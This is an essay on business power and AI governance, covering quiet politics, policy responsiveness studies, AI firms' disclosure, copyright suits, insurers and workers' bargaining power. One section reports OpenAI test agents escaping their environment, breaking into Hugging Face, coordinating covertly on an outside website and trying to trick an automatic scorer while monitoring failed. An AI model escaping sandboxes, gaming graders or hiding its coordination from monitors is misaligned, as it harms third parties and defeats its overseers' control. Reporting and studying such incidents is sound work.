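Pepper Culpepper looked for business power where few people were paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can cost thousands of people their jobs, yet voters seldom follow the rules that govern them. Political parties therefore had little reason to develop expertise on the subject. Legislators and reporters deferred to managers, who largely got the rules they wanted. Culpepper, in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, put his finding in a sentence: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". (Salience is how much attention voters pay to an issue.)

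Culpepper's contrasting case was executive pay, which managers care about at least as much as takeovers, but which voters care about too. In Switzerland, united business groups later lost a popular vote on it. They could still win some fights that drew wide public attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business associations helped defeat an inheritance tax by persuading people that it would put small and medium-sized companies out of business.

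Quiet politics doesn't always favour business. Culpepper cites research on Denmark, where powerful trade unions also benefit from deals that the public never hears about. To benefit, a group needs expertise and a part in the negotiations. In the hiring case, a charity for older people might achieve more with one good statistician and a seat on the regulator's advisory committee than with a demonstration.

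### Whose wishes does policy follow?

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 proposals that pollsters had asked Americans about, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. They estimated support for each proposal among people with middle and high incomes, recorded which interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. In their statistical model, affluent citizens and business groups had substantial influence, with the effect of affluent citizens almost twice that of business groups, while average citizens had little or no influence. Affluent citizens and business groups often wanted different things, so the influence of the affluent was not simply business influence.

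Journalists took the result as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that the two groups agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, and that the rich won only a little more often when they disagreed. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), added that even where the groups differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if officials had ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people who get what they want only because more powerful people want it too have no protection when the two groups disagree.

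The most recent objection is about method. To separate the groups' influence, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, argued that this can hide influence that exists. An invented example shows how. Suppose there are four equally common types of proposal:

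| Type | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 30% |

The affluent support proposals of types A and B more than the poor do, and the poor support types C and D more. Within each pair, a proposal with thirty points more support among the poor is ten points more likely to pass. But combining all four types hides this relationship, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Proposals then pass 30 per cent of the time whether 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the poor support them, so the poor appear to have no influence.

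The table would also fit a government that responded only to the affluent, because a policy's chance of passing never falls as their support rises. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't show which income group officials respond to. But he found that policy did follow the wishes of the public as a whole, even after accounting for the positions of business groups.

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) pressed Enns on what this changes, pointing out that proposals still pass more often when the affluent favor them more than others do. He and Enns agree that the data don't cover the truly rich. The "affluent" here are people at the 90th percentile of income, which was about $155,000 for a family in 2022, or what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together.

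The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence now looks too strong, but the evidence comes only from questions that pollsters thought worth asking. Nobody polls the public on whether hiring software should be tested for age discrimination until someone has proposed it, so neither side's figures cover complaints that never become proposals.

### The banks in 2008

When the financial system nearly collapsed in 2008, the American and British governments both put public money into large banks. Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States*, concluded that the American rescue showed how vulnerable the banks were, although many people saw the bailouts as evidence that banks controlled the government. Even the healthier banks could not defy American regulators, because their future income depended on the American market. In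 Britain, HSBC could refuse to take part because it earned most of its profits abroad, and its refusal wrecked the government's preferred plan.

Both countries had enormous banks that they could not let fail. HSBC had an advantage because it depended less on Britain than American banks did on the United States.

Woll (2016) interpreted the rescues differently, arguing that finance was strongest when banks collectively did nothing and left governments to bear the cost. The two accounts are compatible because banks in general could count on a rescue without lobbying for one, while the terms each bank got depended on whether it could refuse the government's offer.

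This kind of power can be weak even for large investors. Culpepper's 2021 article describes how Hungary put punishing taxes on foreign banks while still courting the German carmakers on which its growth depended. It also cites research finding that Britain's big banks stopped defending their common interests after the crisis, and each looked after itself, once they knew the government would impose harsh reforms.

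### Why slow harms tend to stay quiet

A company is most likely to win on a technical issue that few voters follow, when it can credibly threaten to invest elsewhere and no other industry has a reason to fight it. Its opponents do best after a scandal, or when people can see who has suffered. A strong economy may also help them, but the evidence for this is weakest, given Smith's result.

In the hiring case, most of this favours the software company, because few applicants suspect the program and the company holds the data. Voters were paying attention to AI by the 2026 American elections, but they may not pay attention to a rule about how to test the program's scores. The company is vulnerable because it needs its customers in the country more than the country needs the company, and because some of those customers may turn against it.

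Smith's and Culpepper's findings also complicate Lindblom's case for small steps. He expected small steps to provoke less opposition, but small, technical ones also attract less support. A proposal to ban hiring programs would make the news and might lead every employer in the country to oppose it, while a proposal to lower the permitted gap between age groups from 10 to 8 per cent would probably interest only the companies that have to comply.

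Slow harms sometimes become scandals, though often because of something other than the harm itself. Car deaths had been rising for years before General Motors caused a scandal by spying on its critic. The Cuyahoga River in Ohio, polluted with oil and industrial waste, had caught fire many times before a 1969 fire made the river a national symbol of pollution, and a fire in 1952 had done far more damage. Likewise, six years of missed interviews might get less coverage than one leaked email in which a manager jokes about older applicants.

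A scandal may produce a law, but incremental correction also needs later revisions, which come after most reporters have moved on. Elinson found that business groups that had failed to stop the laws of the early 1970s spent the following years trying to limit them. Vogel noted in 1983 that carmakers had repeatedly won delays in the rules on exhaust fumes and fuel economy. The environmental laws had some protection against this because citizens could sue over missed deadlines without waiting for Congress to regain interest. A legislature that acted on age bias after a leaked email could add similar protection by giving applicants the right to see their scores and sue over them.

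## 2023–2026: What governments and the public can find out about AI firms

Applicants with a right to see their scores could find out whether they had a case. Outsiders have few such rights to see what AI developers know, although some governments now make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Much of the information needed to correct harms gets out only if a company publishes it, an employee talks, or an outsider discovers it.

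### What only the developer knows

| What the developer knows | What others could use it for | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | Judging whether a model was fit to release | System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models |
| Incidents | Fixing the same fault elsewhere | Company announcements, victims, reporters |
| Who uses a model, and for what | Finding out which jobs and people it affects | Figures that the company chooses to release |
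| What unreleased models can do, and how staff use them | Preparing for abilities the public hasn't seen | Outside evaluators, under confidentiality rules |
| Training data and methods | Tracing a fault to its cause | Lawsuits, leaks, some research papers |

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argued that only frontier developers can take the main responsibility for tasks such as watching for illicit use and telling the public about a model's risks. Ball called controlling AI a classic case for muddling through, expected people to solve the problem piecemeal, and doubted that a central regulator could keep up. Developers alter their models almost weekly. Lawmakers wrote many legal definitions of a powerful model before developers trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, so those definitions would have missed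 the first reasoning models.

In the hiring case, suppose that the software company updates its program every month and the labour regulator needs six months to test it for age bias. By the time the regulator reports, the company has released six more versions. It can say that it has already fixed the fault, and nobody else can quickly check. The company may not know why the fault arose if it built the program on a frontier developer's model and the developer keeps its training data secret.

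Ball's remedy is to have government-authorised private bodies inspect developers that volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather leave most AI harms to the courts and to existing law on fraud, contracts and injury. Dickinson fears that regulators without enough expertise would turn to the industry for guidance, and the largest companies would end up shaping the rules. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, but only after somebody sues, and the bookkeeper doesn't know that she has anything to sue over. Ball's scheme would prevent some of the lawsuits that now bring documents out, so its inspectors would have to be good at finding things out themselves.

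### How companies use what they know

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held seventeen interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how AI companies influence American policy. They spoke with academics, think-tank researchers, grant-makers, and current and former congressional staff, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and picked those that mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in fifteen interviews, lobbying and similar contacts in thirteen, influence over academics in ten, and the management of information in nine.

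Companies managed information mostly by withholding it. Interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, that companies said little about their training data, and that they could be slow to answer officials' questions. Companies also shared selected examples of responsible use. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, where critics may have a good case but the military can always produce more figures.

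These counts are better evidence of what experts worried about than of what companies achieved. The table may have prompted some of the answers, and the researchers did not set out to study cases where industry's influence had helped the public. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, in the sense of bending it against the public interest. The interviews also took place in January and February 2024, when there was little AI regulation to capture. By contrast, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

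If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, the evidence should be in their submissions. American agencies usually must invite public comments before issuing a rule, and they often ask for advice earlier as well. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the comments on forty such requests about AI from ten agencies. They used a language model to extract every source cited in 2,664 of the longer comments, and checked its accuracy against comments they had marked up by hand.

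Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length from a university or a civil society group, such as a charity, cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited laws and government documents much more often than individual companies did, so companies may leave the formal arguments to their trade associations.

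Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half did so, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study accounted for 55 per cent of these citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, and thirteen were civil society groups. Discounting industry comments would therefore not be enough for a regulator worried about relying on the same few commenters.

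The study is good evidence that companies do not flood regulators with technical literature, but weaker evidence that they have no advantage in information. Citations point to sources that others can look up, whereas a developer's most valuable knowledge is often in unpublished tests or logs of how people use its product. A company that kept all of this to itself would score low on citations, as would a company with nothing to add. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the evidence changed any rule. They cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

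### When the company doesn't know either

Sometimes a developer has evidence of a harm without noticing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

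Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring systems failed to alert the staff running the test. An internal tool flagged unusual activity only on 19 July, about a week after the attack peaked. OpenAI has since said that it monitors its agents' written reasoning and the tools they use more closely.

A law that requires companies to report incidents can't reveal the ones they have missed. Hugging Face knew about the break-in first, and OpenAI could have traced it to its own agents sooner if it had watched them more closely. Correction in such cases depends on how well companies monitor their own systems, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

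### What outside evaluators can see and print

Some outsiders can examine AI firms' internal models and practices. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models could cause serious harm, has tested models for several developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, those models' written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

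After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that the agents already had a way to produce test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This corrected the usual explanation, given in news reports, that the agents were stealing the answers.

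However, OpenAI decided what the researchers would examine, and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI in September that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website that agents had used to communicate for weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the evaluators any information, and argued that audits should be compulsory, as his bill would make them. METR had thanked OpenAI for its help and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. Both reactions are reasonable, because the access was unusually deep but narrow.

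Companies can also remove material from evaluators' reports. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. In an online comment on an earlier evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed METR's redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

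A report without redactions can also be hard to check. METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It had no redactions to comment on, but noted that Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen an internal draft and received answers to more than two dozen questions, but other readers have to decide how far to trust METR.

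Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how agents evade a monitor could help someone build agents that do it better. But an evaluator that relies on a company's permission is in a position a little like Gary's with US Steel. The companies give METR free access to their models, and any of them could decline to take part next time. This doesn't seem to have made METR timid, since its August report described hundreds of OpenAI's agents joining in an attack. The risk may be greater for a new evaluator that has only one developer to work with.

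By the autumn of 2026 the public knew a great deal about the attack. OpenAI had published a 37-page report admitting that it could have responded earlier to some of the signs. Forlini noted that the report left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's report was more technical. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had disclosed two more unsanctioned actions by agents running on an OpenAI model, and in Congress, Rep. Casar's office raised them in its *Oversight letter to OpenAI*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it acknowledged that the new model was harder to monitor, and Blumenthal cited this in his letter.

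Voluntary disclosure thus helped an elected critic ask better questions, much as Lindblom would have hoped. It also gave OpenAI a reason to disclose less next time, unless its rivals have to disclose as much. The victim of the attack also had technical staff, its own records and strong reasons to publish them, while older applicants who miss out on interviews have none of these.

### The OpenAI dismissals

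Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

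*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three give a different account of their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni said the three were dismissed because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to a reporter and warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

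Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. OpenAI may well be right, since a company with powerful models has to keep some secrets, and employers often have legal reasons to say little about why they dismissed someone. Either way, colleagues who don't know exactly what Korbak lost his job for may avoid anything that resembles it, including conversations with METR that the company allows. OpenAI could reduce this caution by publishing what its staff may tell evaluators.

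So far, the only evidence that colleagues have fallen silent comes from the three. The three could at least make their case in public. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

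### Has anyone kept a question about AI off the agenda?

Secrecy can keep people from forming a complaint, but the test for a nondecision starts with a grievance they already have, and then requires a comparison and a traceable reason for the silence.

A limit on the pace of AI development would fail this test, because people have publicly argued for one. In March 2023, thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. People debated the proposal openly and newspapers around the world covered it, but no leading developer paused.

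A legal limit on replacing workers with AI is a harder case. The comments that Tran and colleagues set aside as near-duplicates included form letters from people in the animation industry, who wrote that OpenAI and Google threatened thousands of middle-class jobs. Hollywood's screenwriters, by comparison, had a union that could stop production. They went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI in writing scripts.

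One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the measures of harm companies prefer draw attention away from AI's effect on labour markets. Another interviewee described companies warning that regulation would help China win an arms race. Such arguments could discourage a legislator from proposing a limit on replacing workers, but neither interviewee named a legislator who had dropped such a proposal or produced a memo or email linking a decision to these arguments.

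This evidence therefore best fits a lack of organised demand and doesn't show suppression. The animators wanted protection for their jobs, but a form letter is a weak way to ask for it. Tran and colleagues left such letters out partly because earlier research had found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. The evidence doesn't show open defeat either, because the animators were fighting a copyright exception that the companies wanted, and nobody had to decide whether employers should be free to replace them.

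More people might demand a limit if they knew which jobs AI was replacing. The developers' usage data could help show this, especially if researchers could compare it with employers' hiring records. The case that a developer was suppressing evidence would be much stronger if a memo showed that it had refused to release the data because the results might lead to regulation.

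## 2023–2026: Other industries in conflict with AI firms

The animators could only send form letters, but some opponents of AI companies can afford lawyers. A newspaper publisher or record label may lose more from an AI product than a lawsuit costs, so it has a reason to sue even if nobody else contributes, and it avoids the collective action problem Olson described. A court can also order a developer to hand over records that regulators and reporters have never seen. Companies fighting for their own profits might therefore correct harms that scattered citizens can't. Business does best on technical questions when no other industry objects, so a fight between industries can matter even if few voters follow it.

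### Anthropic and the authors

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. It emerged that Anthropic had downloaded pirated collections containing millions of books.

American copyright law permits some copying without permission, called fair use. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on books they have legally bought but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose registered books were in the pirated collections.

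That exposed Anthropic to very large damages. A court usually awards $750 for each infringed work, but it can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 books on the final list, the total could have been between $362 million and $72 billion. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. A second judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

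By then the owners of 91.3 per cent of the books had claimed their share, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites some estimates that fewer than a tenth of those eligible file claims in an average class action. Authors' associations and more than 170 publishers had supplied contact details, and the settlement's administrator wrote to nearly 595,000 possible claimants. This fits Olson's account of collective action, since authors join such associations partly for help with contracts, and the lawyers worked for a fee, which the judge set at about $101.5 million.

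Publishers also did well, since they usually take half the payment where a publishing contract is still in force. Writer Beware calculates that Bloomsbury alone will get about $21 million for its 14,087 titles. Authors whose publishers had failed to register their books in time got nothing. About a hundred authors and publishers who had opted out of the settlement filed their own suits.

The settlement made piracy expensive, but it did little about the harm many writers fear most, losing readers to machine-written books. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys a novel for $15 can train on it without paying the author anything more. Authors kept the right to sue over what Claude writes and anything Anthropic did after the settlement.

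### What other courts have decided

In the same week as Alsup's ruling, another California judge found for Meta in a similar case, but suggested that authors might win in other cases if they could show that AI-written books were flooding the market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case. Neither therefore settled the question for other developers.

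The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020 for using Westlaw's summaries of court opinions to train a rival search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the case, and lost its appeal in September 2026. The court stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools of its own, protected its property but also got rid of a competitor five years before the appeal ended, which hurt lawyers who wanted a cheaper search engine.

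The largest case is in New York, where the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The court made OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 outputs in them that reproduced articles word for word, or about one in 830,000 conversations. That is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely does this, but it doesn't show whether readers who get a summary from ChatGPT stop visiting the newspaper.

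No regulator had obtained anything like those conversations. But a lawsuit can inform the judge and the two sides without informing anyone else. OpenAI's full argument about the conversations is under seal, and the public has seen only a redacted version.

By November 2026 both sides had asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, which Hendrix (2026) sorts by side in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Record companies, publishers and the actors' and screenwriters' unions backed the plaintiffs. Technology companies and investors backed OpenAI and Microsoft, but so did library associations and digital rights groups, which have their own reasons for wanting fair use to stay broad. The US government also supported OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo,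 2026).

This is close to what Lindblom hoped for. Each side looks for errors in the other's case, and some participants have raised points that neither side would stress. For example, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't.

### When an opponent becomes a partner

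Many of these disputes end in a licence, which changes what the copyright owner wants. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-made songs cost a record label $15 million a year in lost sales and cost its session musicians $10 million a year in lost work. The label would gain $15 million a year from a law against such songs, so it campaigns for one. Then an AI company offers it a licence worth $20 million a year. The law would now leave the label $5 million a year worse off, because it would recover the lost sales but lose the licence income, so the label opposes it. The musicians are no better off than before, and they no longer have the support of the label and its lawyers.

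Something similar has happened in the music business. Warner Music sued Suno, whose program generates songs, and then became its partner. Boisvert (2026) reports in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno was training on licensed music by September 2026. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal, alleging that the labels licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who had played on them (Law360, *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*). If the union is right, the labels won compensation for a harm and kept the musicians' share.

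But a company can have a stake in AI and still fight particular AI companies. Universal has partnerships with Nvidia and Stability AI, yet in September 2026 it and Sony sued Suno for a second time, over 60,202 more recordings. They alleged that Suno had found a roundabout way to train its newest models on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. The *New York Times* licenses its articles to Amazon while suing OpenAI. Disney was already suing the image generator Midjourney when it agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in it. (The deal fell through in March 2026, after OpenAI decided to close its video app.)

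When one publisher settles by licensing its work, the deal can also help plaintiffs who continue to sue. In the New York case, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, listed such deals as proof that a market for training material exists. If it does, a developer that copies without paying damages that market, which counts against fair use.

Universal's behaviour suggests that licences mostly turn opponents of AI into sellers who want a better price. These sellers will keep suing developers that don't pay, but they have little reason to ask for less AI.

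### Insurers

An insurer can notice harms that its customers can't. Suppose one company insures 300 employers against discrimination claims, and 100 of them use the hiring program. Those 100 average less than one age complaint each a year, so they don't suspect a problem. The insurer sees 100 age complaints a year across all its customers, and if 80 come from employers that use the program, it can spot the pattern without seeing the program's scores. It can then charge those employers more, or refuse to cover them until the software company tests for age bias.

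Car insurers have done something similar for decades by funding the crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group. Carmakers have redesigned cars to do better in those tests.

Many insurers have chosen not to cover AI risks. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, offered optional clauses excluding generative AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November these exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to outsiders, and through policies for professional mistakes. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement cover from state-licensed insurers.

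Insurers have little past data on AI losses, and one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. An insurer covering 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million this year, expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, like house fires in different towns, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone or no one, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $1 billion, which could bankrupt it.

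An exclusion might still make companies more careful, since they would have to pay for any harm themselves, but only if they know about it. Erin Kenneally, the founder of a company that aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, thinks most don't. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Kenneally's argument that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the issue, but Lucas also found that most clients hadn't checked. Exclusions may also leave victims worse off, because a small employer without insurance may be unable to pay what a court awards.

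An insurer that excludes AI also has no reason to study the complaints, so the pattern in the hiring case would go unnoticed again. Some start-ups want to do this work instead. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes one, Harbor, which plans to monitor the AI agents a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. That would give Harbor a financial reason to find faults early, but the $10 million it raised is very little compared with the losses in the example above.

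### Who pays for the power lines

Data centres use so much electricity that they can raise prices for everyone on the same grid. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power plants for being available. The price for 2025–26 was more than nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to existing and expected data centres. A household whose bill went up could hardly have worked out why.

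Power companies had the expertise and a reason to object. In 2024 Talen Energy wanted to sell more electricity from its Pennsylvania nuclear plant directly to an Amazon data centre next door. Two companies that own power lines, Exelon and American Electric Power, protested that Amazon would depend on the grid without paying its share, which could cost other customers up to $140 million a year. The federal energy regulator rejected the arrangement that November. Talen and Amazon made a larger deal in 2025, under which the local utility delivers the power over its own lines.

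In Ohio, AEP's local utility feared that it would build lines for data centres that never opened or used far less power than requested. It proposed special terms for them, which Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed. A group of large industrial customers and the state's advocate for household customers supported the utility. In July 2025 the state regulator ordered big new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they had requested, for up to twelve years, even if they used less. Requests for new connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative.

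This conflict helped people who had taken no part in it more than the other two did, because households share the grid with the companies that complained. But utilities earn a return on the lines they build, so AEP wanted data centres to come, as long as they paid in full. Residents who objected to the noise or to the gas plant next door would have needed support from someone else.

### Harms that appear in no company's accounts

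The companies in these disputes acted because AI threatened their property or sales, or threatened to raise their costs. If people forget how to write without help, or rely on a chatbot for companionship, no publisher or utility loses money, and a firm that sells the help may gain.

Insurance is the best counterexample. Car insurers pay for crash tests to prevent injuries to other people because, when injured people sue, the insurers have to pay. The same could happen with AI. Derek Mobley, who was rejected for more than a hundred jobs, sued the software company Workday over its screening tools. One rejection came before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal judge let him pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies discriminating, but any insurer that covers employers or software companies now has a reason to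 ask about age bias.

A harm can therefore cost a company money even if the victim isn't a business, provided that someone can sue over it. Some losses of skill would give grounds for a lawsuit. If doctors who relied on AI missed more cancers whenever it was unavailable, their patients would sue, and the hospital's insurer might require the doctors to practise without it. Some dependence on chatbots would also give grounds for a lawsuit. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls within weeks.

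Most people who lose a skill or come to depend on a chatbot will never have an injury for which a court could calculate damages. Employees would find it even harder to sue over weaker bargaining power, because they have no legal right to be difficult to replace. Their employer won't complain for them either, since it can now refuse a pay rise it would once have had to grant.

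## 2025–2026: Workers' bargaining power as AI replaces labour

Workers who are hard to replace have influence because their employers, and to some extent their governments, depend on them. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that modern societies serve people fairly well largely because they need people's labour, and that AI could remove that need. If they are right, people harmed by AI would find even small corrections harder to win, because withholding their labour would put less pressure on employers and governments.

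### Why governments and companies need people

In their account, people steer an economy or a state deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also influence it without trying to, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. A government that wants revenue therefore has a reason to educate its citizens, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

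AI that did most work better and more cheaply than people would weaken both kinds of influence. Companies that kept their human staff would lose business to rivals that didn't, so this could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages, and would have less reason to keep their citizens healthy and skilled. Companies could also spend some of their gains on opposing limits on AI, which would make each loss of influence harder to reverse than the last. In the milder outcome, people would live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in decisions. In the worst outcome, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

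This is close to Lindblom's argument about business, applied to everyone else. A health minister who freezes nurses' pay has to worry that they will leave. But if AI could do their work, hospital waiting lists wouldn't grow if nurses left, and the minister would have no reason to reconsider.

Each step could fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume, explicitly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that handing work to AI is not the same as permanently losing control, since people may keep the right to take the work back and institutions that can do so.

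### The comparison with oil states

The main historical parallel in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the rentier state, whose government funds itself from a resource such as oil instead of taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay little tax have a weaker claim to a say in how it spends its money. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait don't tax their citizens' wages, and their ruling families hold most of the power.

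Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo answered in 2011 that such countries may differ in other ways that hold democracy back. They followed countries over time and found little sign that oil income had made those countries more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. That is encouraging for countries that are democratic when AI arrives, although Norway also continued to tax its citizens heavily and still needed their work.

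The parallel is weaker on living standards. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. Both look more like the milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but have little say.

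Oil money is also easier for a government to collect than AI profits. Oil states usually own their oil, whereas AI profits go first to private companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that oil is tied to its location, while AI companies present AI as something any country can grow. A company can move its profits to a low-tax country, so a government may need its citizens' taxes for longer than the comparison with oil states suggests.

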